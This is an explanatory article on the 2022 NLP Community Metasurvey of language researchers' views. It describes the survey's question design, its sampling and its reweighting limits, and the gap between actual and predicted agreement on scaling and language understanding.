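# The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022: what language researchers believed, and what they thought their colleagues believed

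## What the survey asked, and the field it asked in 2022

The NLP Community Metasurvey was an opinion survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems for human language. Eleven researchers, most of them at New York University, ran it in May and June 2022. Julian Michael led the team, which also included Samuel R. Bowman, Angelica Chen, Ari Holtzman, Divyam Madaan, Aaron Mueller, Nikita Nangia, Richard Yuanzhe Pang, Alicia Parrish, Jason Phang and Alex Wang. The team aimed the survey at people who publish regularly in the field, defined as those with at least two papers in the previous three years at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. Of these people, 327 completed the survey.

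Respondents saw 32 contested statements, on subjects from the influence of industry to the chance of an AI catastrophe. For each one, they said whether they agreed and guessed what share of the target population would agree. The organisers called the second question a "meta-question", which gave the survey its name.

One statement in the survey was that scaling up existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, will be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. This view is called scaling maximalism. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) report in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* that 17% of respondents who took a side agreed with it, while respondents' average guess at the level of agreement was 47%.

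### The vocabulary of the questions

Phone apps that translate foreign menus are a product of NLP research. The field dates from the 1940s and mixes engineering with science. Some researchers mainly want to build a program that translates well, others want to understand how language works, and many want both.

A language model is a system trained to predict text, which lets it generate text too. The word suggestions above a phone keyboard come from a small one. If you type "see you at the train", the keyboard suggests "station", because that word often follows in the text the model learned from. To write at length, a model repeatedly predicts the next word and adds it to the text. Many tasks can be done this way. If the text so far is an English sentence followed by "in French:", a good prediction of what comes next is a translation.

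Scaling means improving a model by adding computation, data and parameters (the numbers inside it that training adjusts) while keeping the method much the same. The standard example in 2022 was the step from OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and showed that scaling up greatly improved a model's ability to do a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on progress in AI, noted that GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability, and that average accuracy across 42 benchmarks (standard tests) rose with model size. GPT-3 beat specially trained systems on some tasks but not on others, including a well-known test of reading comprehension.

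Linguistic structure, in the survey's sense, means explicit representations of language taken from linguistic theory, such as the sentence diagrams taught in school. "She saw the man with the telescope" has two readings, and a diagram of the sentence, which linguists call a syntax tree, records whether "with the telescope" modifies "saw" or "the man". Other representations record which sense of "bank" a writer meant, or show who did what to whom as a graph. An ordinary language model receives only the text, but researchers were still building linguistic structure into systems in 2022. *ACL 2022 Highlights* (Ruder, 2022) describes one that won an award at that year's ACL conference: KinyaBERT, a model for the Rwandan language Kinyarwanda, which uses a separate program to split words into stems and affixes before the neural network processes them.

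An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system that makes it prefer some solutions to others before it sees data. People have them too. Someone who finds a bakery shut on two Mondays in a row concludes that it closes on Mondays, though the same evidence fits a bakery that closes on the 2nd and the 9th of the month. Data always fit more than one rule, so every learning system needs some inductive bias. NLP researchers disagreed about strong biases that experts design on purpose. The survey's examples were universal grammar (the hypothesis that innate constraints limit what a human language can be), symbolic systems, and basic operations that imitate human cognition.

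### The field in the spring of 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five months after the survey closed. The large models that NLP researchers were arguing about in May were GPT-3 and PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model Google had announced in April.

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about these years, including Michael and Bowman. They spoke after ChatGPT had changed their field, and the magazine edited their words for length, so their accounts may overstate some of the drama. They mostly agree on the outline of events.

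In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly every large language model since. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembered one of its inventors, Jakob Uszkoreit, telling academics at a workshop that the design owed little to any insight about language. She recalled the audience deciding that it was all hacks. In October 2018, Google released BERT, a transformer that broke one benchmark record after another. Bowman often had to check the results that other teams submitted to a public leaderboard, and he noticed that many came from old or simple ideas applied at a larger scale.

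GPT-3 unsettled people in a way that BERT had not. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, gave it logic questions to show his group that it was a party trick, and ended up admitting that it was more than that. Yejin Choi was more reserved, judging about two-thirds of the commonsense knowledge GPT-3 produced to be good, up from near zero for GPT-2.

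OpenAI kept the model private and charged for access. Customers sent it text through an interface called an API, and some researchers dismissed experiments done this way as "API science" because nobody outside the company could properly reproduce them. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen thought that testing GPT-3 amounted to checking a company's product for free. Bowman said that the people in industry who did the early work on scaling had never had much to do with academic NLP, that academics saw them as outsiders, and that the two groups seldom talked. This matters for the survey because either group could easily misjudge how many people in the other held a given view.

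Meanwhile, researchers were arguing about whether language models could learn meaning. In 2020 Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller argued in a paper that a model that learns only from the form of text can never learn what the text means. They compared such a model to a clever octopus that picks up the patterns in human messages without learning what life on land is like. Bender told Quanta Magazine that the paper was Koller's idea, and that he expected it to end the arguments she kept having on Twitter. The arguments continued, and Michael answered the paper with a blog post of the same length as a paper. In 2021 Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and others published a second paper, on the dangers of ever-larger language models. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India said the whole community took sides over it, and she left Twitter because of the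 stress. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, read the sceptical linguists on Substack and the advocates of scaling on Twitter, so his impression of the field's views depended a good deal on which site he was reading.

Michael and Bowman already had opinions when the team wrote its questions about understanding and scale. Michael had publicly attacked the octopus paper, and Bowman had come to see scale as the main factor in how far the technology would go.

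The ACL's 2022 conference met in Dublin from 22 to 27 May, in the middle of the survey, and members of the team handed out flyers there. Ruder, who gave an invited talk, found that language diversity and prompting were two of the most noticeable themes. Prompting means getting a language model to do a task by wording its input well, and researchers who work on it mostly take large models as given. But in a session on the "next big ideas", senior researchers proposed other directions for the field. Heng Ji called for more structure in models, Eduard Hovy wanted the field to rediscover explicit representations of knowledge, Hang Li proposed joining neural networks to symbolic logic, and Marco Baroni imagined separate networks that solve problems by communicating with one another. According to Ruder, none of the speakers proposed simply building bigger models.

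Respondents who judged the field by that stage would probably not have guessed that 47% of it were scaling maximalists. The impression probably came from elsewhere, and Michael and colleagues point to the popular discussion around recent scaled-up models, citing PaLM. This fits the recollection of Dugan, who came across the survey in Dublin, at his first conference. He remembered it as showing a field divided between linguists who distrusted language models, people somewhere in between, and a "completely crazy side" who thought that scaling would lead to general intelligence. He dismissed that last group until ChatGPT came out.

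### Why ask people to guess

In the survey, a "sociological belief" is a belief about what other people in the field believe. *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey* (Michael, 2022), posted to a linguistics mailing list on 19 May, describes this more plainly as "what people think people think".

Researchers constantly rely on beliefs about what their colleagues think. An author deciding how much of an introduction to devote to justifying an approach is guessing how many readers already accept it. Michael and colleagues give two examples of how the guess can go wrong. A researcher may work to defend a position that most colleagues already hold, mistakenly thinking it controversial. Or the researcher may argue from a premise that seems well established but that much of the audience rejects.

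Someone who believes that nearly half the field are scaling maximalists might frame a paper on syntax as a rebuttal of scaling maximalism, when most readers would already agree with the rebuttal. The risk of assuming a disputed premise is clearest on the question of whether language models can understand language. Respondents split 51 to 49 on it, and the organisers conclude that a paper that takes either answer for granted will not communicate well with a broad NLP audience.

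They also mention missed opportunities, which are harder to see because they don't appear in the literature. A student who would like to bring linguistics into a project, but expects reviewers to have no patience for it, may never start.

Mistakes like these could in principle correct themselves as people talk, but Michael and colleagues doubt that the usual channels are enough. Invited talks, panels and social media amplify people who are already prominent and opinions that are already controversial, and researchers tend to gather with others like themselves. Hearing more from the same people doesn't help anyone estimate how many others silently disagree, but a survey does if its respondents are reasonably typical.

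The organisers insist that their results are descriptive and that no majority vote can settle these issues. Publishing the counts also carries some risk, since people who find themselves in a small minority may go quiet and everyone else may feel free to ignore them.

### Two versions of the paper

The organisers posted their results on the preprint server arXiv in August 2022. The peer-reviewed version came out in July 2023 in the proceedings of the ACL's annual meeting in Toronto, where Michael and colleagues presented it as a poster in a track with the theme "Reality Check". By then three of the eleven organisers listed an AI company among their affiliations: Parrish was at Google, Wang at Cohere, and Bowman at both Anthropic and New York University.

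Both versions report the same survey. The 2023 text moves the question-by-question discussion into an appendix and adds a long section on limitations. In it, the authors acknowledge that the sample tilts towards Twitter users and residents of the United States. They chose not to correct for this statistically because they had no reliable figures for the make-up of the target population, and too few answers from some groups, such as researchers in Asia, to give those answers more weight. They also concede that the strong wording of many statements could have biased the answers.

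ChatGPT had been out for seven months by the time of the Toronto meeting, and OpenAI had released GPT-4. The authors added a short passage on how views of scale and general intelligence might have changed since the survey. They wrote that more training data had kept bringing gains, but that the best models also used new techniques, which a strict scaling maximalist would not have expected them to need. They had no new survey responses, so every percentage in the 2023 paper describes opinion in May and June 2022.

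## How the survey was built, from the philosophers' surveys to the pilots of early 2022

### The philosophers' surveys of 2009

Michael's team took the idea for its survey from philosophy. In November 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed their fellow philosophers on 30 contested questions, such as whether God exists and whether people have free will. They called it the PhilPapers Survey, after an online index of philosophical writing. As soon as it closed, they opened a metasurvey, in which people predicted its results.

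Bourget and Chalmers became interested in predictions while thinking about received wisdom, the views that members of a field may assume without argument. *What do philosophers believe?* (2014) argues that whether a view gets this treatment is more likely to depend on what most people believe most people believe than on what most people believe. Mistakes about colleagues' views do the same kind of harm in philosophy as in NLP. In one of the paper's examples, a philosopher weakens her own article by leaving out a distinction that she wrongly thinks most colleagues reject.

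The survey went to all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, which were chosen for their strength in analytic philosophy and were mostly in English-speaking countries. Each person got an email invitation and, if necessary, two reminders, and 931 of them (47%) answered. Anyone else could also take the survey, which brought the total to 3,226 respondents, but Bourget and Chalmers concentrated on the target group.

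Each question consisted of a topic and a few briefly worded options, for example "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Respondents could "accept" an option, "lean toward" it, skip the question, or choose one of nine other replies, such as "undecided", "accept both", or "no fact of the matter". The software shuffled the order of the questions and of the options for each person.

For the metasurvey, people who had already given their own answers went through the same 30 questions again. The questionnaire, PhilPapers' *The Philosophical Metasurvey* (2009), required them to give an exact percentage of the target group for each option and for "other", which included skipping. This was hard work, and turnout suffered. PhilPapers counted 727 participants, fewer than a quarter of those who took the main survey, and 438 of them were professional philosophers or had a doctorate in philosophy.

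Bourget and Chalmers found that individual philosophers were typically quite inaccurate in estimating their colleagues' views. Guesses that are too high can cancel guesses that are too low, but the profession's average guess also substantially overestimated or underestimated the support for a number of important positions.

Bourget and Chalmers repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2020, putting 100 questions to about 2,000 philosophers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reported that some views had shifted over the decade.

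### What the NLP team kept and what it changed

The NLP survey has the same basic structure as the philosophers' survey. It covers about 30 disputed issues, lets people answer firmly or tentatively, and reports results for a precisely defined group, though others can also respond.

The main change was to combine the metasurvey with the survey, which made predictions easier to collect and meant that opinions and predictions came from largely the same people. The team also made guessing quicker by asking for a 20-point range instead of an exact percentage.

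The other big change was in the wording. Bourget and Chalmers used bare labels because spelling a position out requires many arbitrary choices and introduces new ambiguities. They also expected people to report the results by label anyway ("so many per cent of philosophers are Platonists"), and thought such reports would mislead least if the questions had used the same labels.

Michael's team wrote full sentences instead. Their paper gave each statement a short heading, which respondents never saw. The heading "LMs understand language" stands for the much more careful statement that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. A respondent could agree and still think that no model of 2022 understood anything. Someone who sees only the heading could therefore easily misread the 51% agreement, which is the problem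 Bourget and Chalmers wanted to avoid.

### Choosing and testing the statements

The eleven organisers began with a long list of possible questions and four criteria. They wanted issues that NLP researchers often discuss and publicly disagree about. They wanted issues on which the community tends to reflect on itself, especially where people seem to see themselves as a minority with a "hot take" or as a majority that can take something for granted. They also wanted issues where knowing the real distribution of opinion might help researchers communicate.

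After some discussion, the organisers voted, kept roughly the top 30 and chose the agree/disagree format. The final survey had 32 statements in six sections: the state of the field (six statements), scale and inductive bias (four), AGI and major risks (four), language understanding (three), promising research programmes (seven) and ethics (eight). A further question asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, and respondents ranked the possible answers by how popular they expected each to be.

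Michael and colleagues call their choice of questions subjective. Bourget and Chalmers were equally open about theirs, admitting that each of them had allowed himself one "pet question" from his own research area. The NLP organisers looked for issues on which people already had some picture of the majority view, and on which correcting that picture might be useful. A large average gap between predicted and actual opinions on these issues would therefore not prove that NLP researchers misjudge each other on everything. They might do much better on questions that nobody argues about.

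In February and March 2022 Michael ran six pilot studies with about 26 people from computer science and linguistics departments, mostly in the United States. Some groups worked more on AI ethics and others more on machine learning, so that people with different views would see the drafts. Participants took the survey and then joined a group video call, where Michael asked which questions seemed leading, vague or tricky, or rested on unnecessary assumptions. He also asked why someone might refuse to answer a question or give up halfway. The team then revised the instructions and the wording.

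Pilots like these are good at catching phrases that irritate one side of a debate. Bourget and Chalmers, who tested their questions on about 50 philosophers in three rounds, had to drop the obvious questions about political philosophy because "liberalism" means different things in different countries. A mostly American group would be less likely to notice such a problem. The NLP survey's pilots also ended before Google announced PaLM in April, so the testers had slightly older models in mind than the respondents did when they read the statements about "recent developments" in large-scale modelling.

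### Four answers and three ways out

For each statement, respondents chose between "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". The organisers left out a neutral option to push people to consider which side they stood on. They instructed anyone with even a slight preference to use a "weakly" answer, for example if their view was "depends, leaning positive" or "depends, leaning negative".

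Respondents could also choose one of three answers that took neither side. "Insufficiently informed on the issue" was for those who did not understand the statement or its subject well enough to have an opinion. "Question is ill-posed" was for those who rejected the choice between agreeing and disagreeing, or who saw no coherent way to read the statement. "Prefer not to say" was for those who felt uncomfortable with every other answer. Each section ended with a comment box, and the organisers particularly invited explanations from people who had called a question ill-posed or preferred not to answer it.

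None of these options suited people who understood a statement and found it coherent but were undecided. The philosophers' survey had an "agnostic/undecided" option for such people. In the NLP survey they had to pick a side, choose an opt-out that did not quite fit, or leave the question blank.

Opt-outs stayed below 20% on every statement and below 10% on three-quarters of them. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that their approach worked, and it did get most people to take a side. But opt-outs would also be low if many undecided people had followed the instructions and picked whichever side they leaned towards that day.

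The organisers also chose not to define "artificial general intelligence" or "understand". They expected some respondents to object to any definition, and defining "understand" might have settled the question in advance. Instead they told people to answer according to how they thought the community should use each term. Many respondents commented that this made the section on language understanding harder and that they would have liked a fixed definition, though only 3–5% called any of its questions ill-posed.

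The drawback is that the percentages mix disagreement about the facts with disagreement about what words mean. Two researchers could agree completely on what a language model can do and still give opposite answers because one reserves the word "understand" for creatures with bodies and experiences. The organisers accepted this because they also wanted to measure disagreement about how to use the word.

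### From answers to percentages

At the end of each section, respondents saw its statements again in a table and predicted what percentage of people would mark "agree" or "weakly agree". They chose one of five ranges: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. They could skip a prediction, but the organisers encouraged a best guess.

Respondents had to make predictions about the target population, which the organisers then estimated at about 5,650 people. The instructions listed the qualifying venues by name. If the organisers had asked about "the field", one respondent might have pictured engineers at Google and another might have pictured linguists, and neither guess would have had a definite true value to compare it with.

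An invented example shows how Michael and colleagues turn the answers into the figures in their paper. Ten people respond to a statement. Three agree, two weakly agree, one weakly disagrees, two disagree, and two opt out. The agreement rate leaves out the two who opted out and counts both kinds of agreement together:

(3 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 5/8 = 62.5%

All ten also make a prediction. The calculation treats each prediction as the midpoint of its range.

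| Predicted range | Counted as | People who chose it | People × midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 10% | 2 | 20 |
| 20–40% | 30% | 3 | 90 |
| 40–60% | 50% | 3 | 150 |
| 60–80% | 70% | 1 | 70 |
| 80–100% | 90% | 1 | 90 |
| Total | | 10 | 420 |

Dividing 420 by ten gives a predicted agreement of 42%. The gap is the agreement rate minus the predicted agreement, here 62.5 − 42 = +20.5 percentage points. A positive gap means a view is more common than people think. For scaling maximalism the gap is 17 − 47 = −30 points, so the view is much rarer than people think. Using midpoints introduces some error, since someone who expects 21% and someone who expects 39% both count as 30%.

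Leaving out the opt-outs widens the gap in this example. The philosophers' metasurvey counted everyone, including people who skipped the question. By that method, agreement would be five out of ten, or 50%, and the gap from the prediction of 42% would shrink to 8 points. The NLP team also asked respondents to predict agreement "of those on the agree/disagree spectrum", so the comparison is consistent as long as people remembered that condition while guessing.

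The gap also doesn't show how much the predictions varied. If half the respondents had chosen the lowest range and half the highest, the predicted agreement would be 50%. On an evenly split issue, the gap would then be zero even though every guess was 40 points off.

At the end of the survey, the organisers asked people how confident they were in their predictions, intending to use the answers in the analysis. They considered dropping the predictions of the less confident. But the people who called themselves completely confident had the largest average error, and most differences between the confidence groups were not statistically significant, so the organisers kept everyone's predictions.

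### What counts as agreement

The agreement rate shows which way people lean but not how strongly. The 62.5% in the example would be the same whether all five people on the agreeing side were certain or barely leaning that way.

One statement in the survey predicted an "NLP winter" within ten years, in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak. The agreement rate was 30%, but only 7% chose "agree". The rest of that 30% chose "weakly agree", which the instructions recommended for "depends, leaning positive". Saying that 30% of NLP researchers expected a winter is therefore correct by the survey's definition, but misleading about how worried they were.

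The survey's headline percentages, for disagreement as well as agreement, don't show how strongly people held their views. The 83% who rejected scaling maximalism include people who only leaned against it. Even splits are the hardest to interpret, because 51% agreement could come from two convinced camps or from many people with weak preferences. Someone writing a paper on the question should expect strong opposition in the first case, but probably has a good chance of persuading people in the second.

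Michael and colleagues warn about this and ask readers to keep the "weakly" answers in mind. Their charts show the four answers separately, and they use the whole scale to calculate which opinions go together, so only the single percentages that people quote lose the information.

Predictions could suffer from the same problem. The form's instructions counted "weakly agree" as agreement, but respondents who forgot this and counted only firm believers would have guessed too low. That might explain part of some positive gaps, but it can't explain the result on scaling maximalism, where people guessed far too high.

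### The argument over leading statements

Most of the statements take one side and put it strongly. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the answers, because the framing of a statement may make people more or less likely to agree with it, and a statement may also contain an unstated assumption. For instance, a respondent asked whether most research on explainable models is "on the wrong track" has to accept that the research is on a single track.

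In the section on research programmes, agreeing with any of the seven statements meant criticising what the field was currently doing. People who fill in questionnaires tend to agree with the statements they are given, and if NLP researchers did so here, the results would overstate their dissatisfaction with the field. This tendency can't have been overwhelming, since the four "wrong track" statements got between 37% and 50% agreement and the statement on scaling maximalism got only 17%, but it could still have had a smaller effect.

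A standard way to check for wording effects is to write each statement in two versions, one the negation of the other, and show each respondent one of them at random. Half the sample would see a statement that the field focuses too much on scale, and half would see a statement that it does not. If the wording had no effect, the share agreeing with one version would match the share disagreeing with the other, and any difference would measure the effect. The philosophers' survey instead offered the rival positions side by side in random order.

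Michael and colleagues decided against negated versions of the statements because the extra variables would have complicated the analysis and made the results harder to interpret. They wanted one uniform format, which also kept the meta-question simple. Splitting the 327 people in the target group between two versions would also have left only about 160 answers for each. They add that a survey about controversies cannot entirely avoid strong opinions and disputable assumptions, and that they tried to limit their effects through the pilots, opt-outs and comment boxes.

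Their most interesting argument is that a statement's direction is part of what the survey measured. A statement like the one on scaling is associated with a camp people already know, and respondents may be saying whether they belong to it. The people who would defend an opinion are not necessarily those who would attack its negation. This is a good reason to care about which version respondents saw, but also a reason to show both, because if the two versions divide respondents differently, a survey with only one captures only part of their opinion.

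The organisers accept some of this. They suggest reading the answers as something between sincere belief and signalling, and they trust the gaps more than the percentages because any distortion should affect answers and predictions equally. Respondents saw the same wording both times, which supports the argument. But the argument fails if people read a statement literally when giving their own view, and loosely, as the slogan of a camp, when guessing at others'. A researcher enthusiastic about scale might well have rejected the claim that it would solve practically any important problem, while colleagues who knew of that enthusiasm predicted a "yes". Some of the 30-point gap on scaling maximalism could have arisen this way, but nobody can say how much without a milder version of the statement to compare it with.

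## Who answered in May and June 2022

Anyone who worked in NLP could take the survey through an open link. The organisers said it would take about 20 minutes, and they had to recruit respondents.

### Finding respondents

The organisers emailed the ACL's members through the society's website and posted several tweets, the first of which was retweeted more than 100 times. They also posted in a few labs' Slack channels and in one with more than 470 members that NLP researchers had set up during the 2020 ACL conference. The four organisers who handed out flyers in Dublin also had stickers reading "I took the NLP survey". Michael asked readers of his call for participation to share it with their mailing lists, Slack groups and Twitter followers.

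To bring in senior researchers, the organisers sent personal invitations to 568 authors who had published at least eight qualifying papers since 2019. They had to look up the addresses by hand, so they did not cover everyone who qualified. They also noticed that hardly anyone in China was answering, so one of them shared the survey on WeChat, where a few machine learning researchers in China reposted it. Many of the invited authors were based in Asia, but Michael and colleagues report that these efforts brought in few responses.

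The organisers promised to donate $10 for each of the first 1,000 respondents, who could choose among four causes. They gave $4,570 in total. GiveWell's fund for highly effective charities got $1,650, the Distributed AI Research Institute $1,140, the World Health Organization's COVID-19 fund $950 and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, $830. Another 23 respondents named no charity.

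Of the 327 respondents in the target population, 37% had heard of the survey on Twitter, 21% through the ACL email, 19% through another mailing list or a channel such as Slack, 15% by word of mouth, and 3% (ten people) from flyers or stickers. But the question was how people had last heard of the survey before deciding to take it, so someone who picked up a sticker in Dublin and later followed a link in a tweet would probably have answered "Twitter".

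### A twentieth of the target population

Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 said they belonged to the target population. The results cover only those 327, and the organisers did not check whether they qualified.

Using the ACL's online archive of papers, the organisers counted 6,323 people in the target population during the survey period, so the 327 respondents make up 5.2% of it. The instructions had put the population at about 5,650, but this probably made little difference to the predictions, since respondents were guessing a percentage.

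The 5.2% is the share of the target population who answered. It isn't a response rate in the usual sense, because nobody knows how many of the 6,323 people in that population saw an invitation. The philosophers' survey of 2009 had a response rate of 47%. People who don't answer can change the overall picture far more when a twentieth of a group answers than when almost half does. The 83% of respondents who rejected scaling maximalism are about 4% of the target population, and any claim about the people who didn't answer depends on how closely they resemble those who did.

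### Where they lived and worked

Michael and colleagues compared respondents with the ACL's membership in the summer of 2021. The membership figures were the best official ones available, but members are not quite the same group as the target population, because people can join without publishing, and published researchers can let their membership lapse.

| | Survey respondents | ACL members, 2021 |
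|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 35% |
| Europe | 23% | 29% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 8% | 26% |
| of which China | 3% | 9% |
| of which India | 1% | 5% |
| of which Japan | 0.8% | 5% |
| Students | 35% | 53% |

The percentages for Asia represent very few people, about ten in China and about three each in India and Japan. The sample looks much more representative by gender. Men were 67% of respondents and women 25%, close to the 70% and 24% at the ACL's 2017 conference in Vancouver, the latest figures the organisers had.

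Most respondents were academics (73%), with 22% in industry and 4% in government or non-profit jobs. Faculty and senior managers made up 41%, and 39% of respondents had more than 20 NLP publications. The organisers suspected that academics and senior people were over-represented, but had no figures for the target population to check this against.

*The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023), a later study of industry's presence in NLP research, gives a rough check. The researchers picked one author at random from each paper at the 2022 ACL conference, where the organisers were handing out stickers, and looked up their CVs and web pages. Of the 681 authors in the final sample, 30% had a company affiliation and 37% were students.

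The survey probably underrepresented industry researchers, at 22% against 30%, but not by a huge margin. Students were barely underrepresented, at 35% against 37%. The 53% student share among ACL members probably reflects who joins the society more than who publishes.

The comparison is rough. Many authors at a single conference would not have had the two papers that the survey required, and newcomers are more likely to be students. The 30% may also include professors and students with a second post at a company, while the survey asked where people *primarily* worked. Counting them would make the shortfall in industry researchers look bigger than it was.

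The shortage of industry respondents is more puzzling because the sample had too many Americans. Abdalla and colleagues found company affiliations among 35% of authors in the United States, 31% in China and 19% in Europe. The combination of too many Americans and too few people from industry suggests that the invitations spread mainly through American universities.

### Chance and selection

A sample can be misleading because of chance or selection. Even a fair draw of 327 names will, by chance, contain slightly too many people on one side of a question or the other. Selection happens when some kinds of people are more likely than others to end up in the sample.

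Chance is easy to calculate. For a random sample of n people of whom a share p agree, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is about ±5 percentage points for a statement that splits 327 people evenly, and about ±4 for scaling maximalism, which 17% agreed with. It rises to ±6 for an evenly split statement on which a fifth of respondents took no side. It is much wider for small groups. For the 72 respondents from industry, it is about ±11 points on a statement that 58% of them agreed with.

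Michael and colleagues show similar margins in their charts. They calculated them with the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the actual answers, allowing repeats, and records how much the percentage varies.

These margins account only for chance. The organisers did not sample at random, so the total error could be larger. A larger sample would reduce the error from chance but not the error from selection. With 3,000 answers collected by the same routes, and the same surplus of Americans, the margin for an even split would have fallen to about ±2 points, and the results would have looked more trustworthy than they were.

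### One reweighting, worked through

The standard way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to reweight it. If a group makes up 10% of the sample and 20% of the population, each of its members counts double.

The statement that private firms have too much influence over the field is a good test, because it has one of the clearest splits by employer. Among academics 82% agreed, and among industry researchers 58%. The sample had 240 academics and 72 people from industry, so combining the two groups as they stand gives

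(240 × 82 + 72 × 58) / 312 = 76.5%

This is close to the 77% in the paper's charts. (The text of the paper has 74%, which fits the figures for the two groups less well.) Now suppose that half of the target population worked in industry:

0.5 × 82 + 0.5 × 58 = 70%

That's seven points lower than the published figure, but still a large majority. Half is also probably too high. With the 30% that Abdalla and colleagues found, the result is 0.7 × 82 + 0.3 × 58, or about 75%, which makes the correction smaller than the margin of sampling error.

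The size of a correction is the error in a group's share of the sample multiplied by how differently that group answers. Here, industry's share rises by about seven points, from 23% of the two groups to 30%, and the groups' opinions differ by 24 points, so the result moves by less than two points. The effect of employer would be smaller for most statements, because this was the strongest link the organisers found between any personal characteristic and any answer.

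### Why the organisers refused to reweight

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons for leaving their results uncorrected.

One reason for not weighting the sample was the lack of reliable figures for the target population. Weighting it to match the ACL's members instead could have introduced a new bias. For example, raising the share of students from 35% to 53% would probably have made the sample less like the field's published authors.

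But they could have collected the data. To count the 6,323 people in the target population, they must already have had a list of names. Looking up the employers and countries of a random 400 would have been enough to estimate the share in industry to within about five percentage points. This is tedious but feasible, and five people did much the same for 701 authors in *The Elephant in the Room*.

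The organisers also argued that giving more weight to small groups would mostly amplify noise. This is true of single countries but less of a problem for broad regions. If they had weighted the United States, Asia and the Pacific, and everywhere else to match the ACL's membership, the 26 or so respondents from Asia and the Pacific would each have counted more than three times, and the margin of error for an evenly split statement would have grown from about 5.4 points to about 6.6. Weighting by employer would have added almost nothing to the margin, because 72 people from industry are enough to represent 30% of the field.

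The organisers' best reason against reweighting is that it assumes the members of a group who answered are typical of those who didn't, and the few respondents in Asia probably weren't. The survey was in English and spread mainly through Twitter, which the Chinese government blocks, and through the contacts of a team based in the United States. A researcher in Beijing who found it and took part is more likely than most colleagues there to share American researchers' interests and arguments. The organisers cite a study by Bingchen Zhao and colleagues that found a significant disconnect between American and Chinese machine learning research in who cites whom. Counting the ten or so respondents in China three times would have made them represent nearly 600 people, without making them any more typical of those people.

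This is a good argument against trusting a reweighted figure for Asia, but it doesn't make the unweighted figure any more reliable. Using the unweighted figure also assumes that the missing researchers in Asia think like a sample in which 58% live in the United States. Neither assumption is very plausible. The organisers could have published both sets of figures to show which results depended on the choice. Instead, they put an interactive version of the results online, with breakdowns by group, so readers can try corrections like the one above, one characteristic at a time.

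### Which results are most at risk

A skewed sample distorts results most where opinion is evenly split and the over-represented group leans one way. The clearest case is the statement that language models could understand language, which 51% accepted. Respondents in the United States agreed far more often (61%) than those in Europe (31%). For the total to be 51%, agreement among everyone outside the United States must have averaged about 37%. If Americans were 35% of the target population, as they are of ACL members, agreement would fall to about 46%. That estimate is crude, since it treats the few respondents from Asia as typical, but it shows that this survey can't establish which side had the majority. The organisers' broader conclusion that the field was divided holds either way.

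The rejection of scaling maximalism is much less vulnerable to the shortage of industry researchers. The organisers mention that the shortage could have affected this result, because people associate scaling with industry. But even if everyone who agreed worked in industry, about 74% of industry respondents would have agreed. In a population split evenly between industry and academia, total agreement would then be 37%, which is twice the published figure but still a minority. With 30% in industry, it would be 22%.

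This calculation covers only people who published regularly at ACL venues, and many of the strongest believers in scaling did not. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, for example, appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A researcher with a dozen papers there and none at ACL venues was outside the target population. Quoting the 17% as the view of "AI researchers" therefore applies it to a broader group than the organisers surveyed.

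Selection by attitude is harder to deal with, because no official statistics record attitudes. The organisers concede that some personalities and attitudes probably made people more likely to take part. The first example question in Michael's call for participation was whether the field was devoting too many resources to scaling up. A researcher fed up with ever-larger models had an obvious reason to spend 20 minutes on the survey, as did an enthusiast tired of hearing complaints. Someone without strong feelings had less reason. People who are content with their field seldom seek out a survey about its controversies, so if this selection happened, it would matter most for the large majorities that were critical of the field, such as the 67% who thought most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value.

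Twitter users may also be overrepresented. Of the respondents, 18% regularly posted about NLP on Twitter and another 58% followed the discussion there, but nobody knows the figures for the target population. Michael and colleagues point out that most respondents had heard of the survey somewhere other than Twitter. That is only weak evidence against overrepresentation, since someone can use Twitter every day and still hear of a survey by email, and only 21% said that they did not follow NLP there.

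They also argue that the results would be useful even if they described Twitter's NLP community better than the field as a whole, because much of the public debate takes place on Twitter. That is reasonable for anyone who wants to know what participants in that debate think. The argument is weaker for the meta-questions, which asked respondents to estimate the views of the whole target population, including people who never use Twitter. If Twitter users did differ from their colleagues, a respondent could have guessed the field's opinion correctly and still have looked wrong when compared with the survey's results.

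## Is scaling enough? The 2022 answers and what followed

### The Bitter Lesson and the case against it

The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

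One of his examples is computer chess, where most researchers tried to build a human understanding of the game into their programs. In 1997, a machine that relied on massive search instead beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical models in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less.

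Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, while researchers plan as if it were constant. Adding their own knowledge usually helps within a single project. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, but the added knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that stop it from using that computation.

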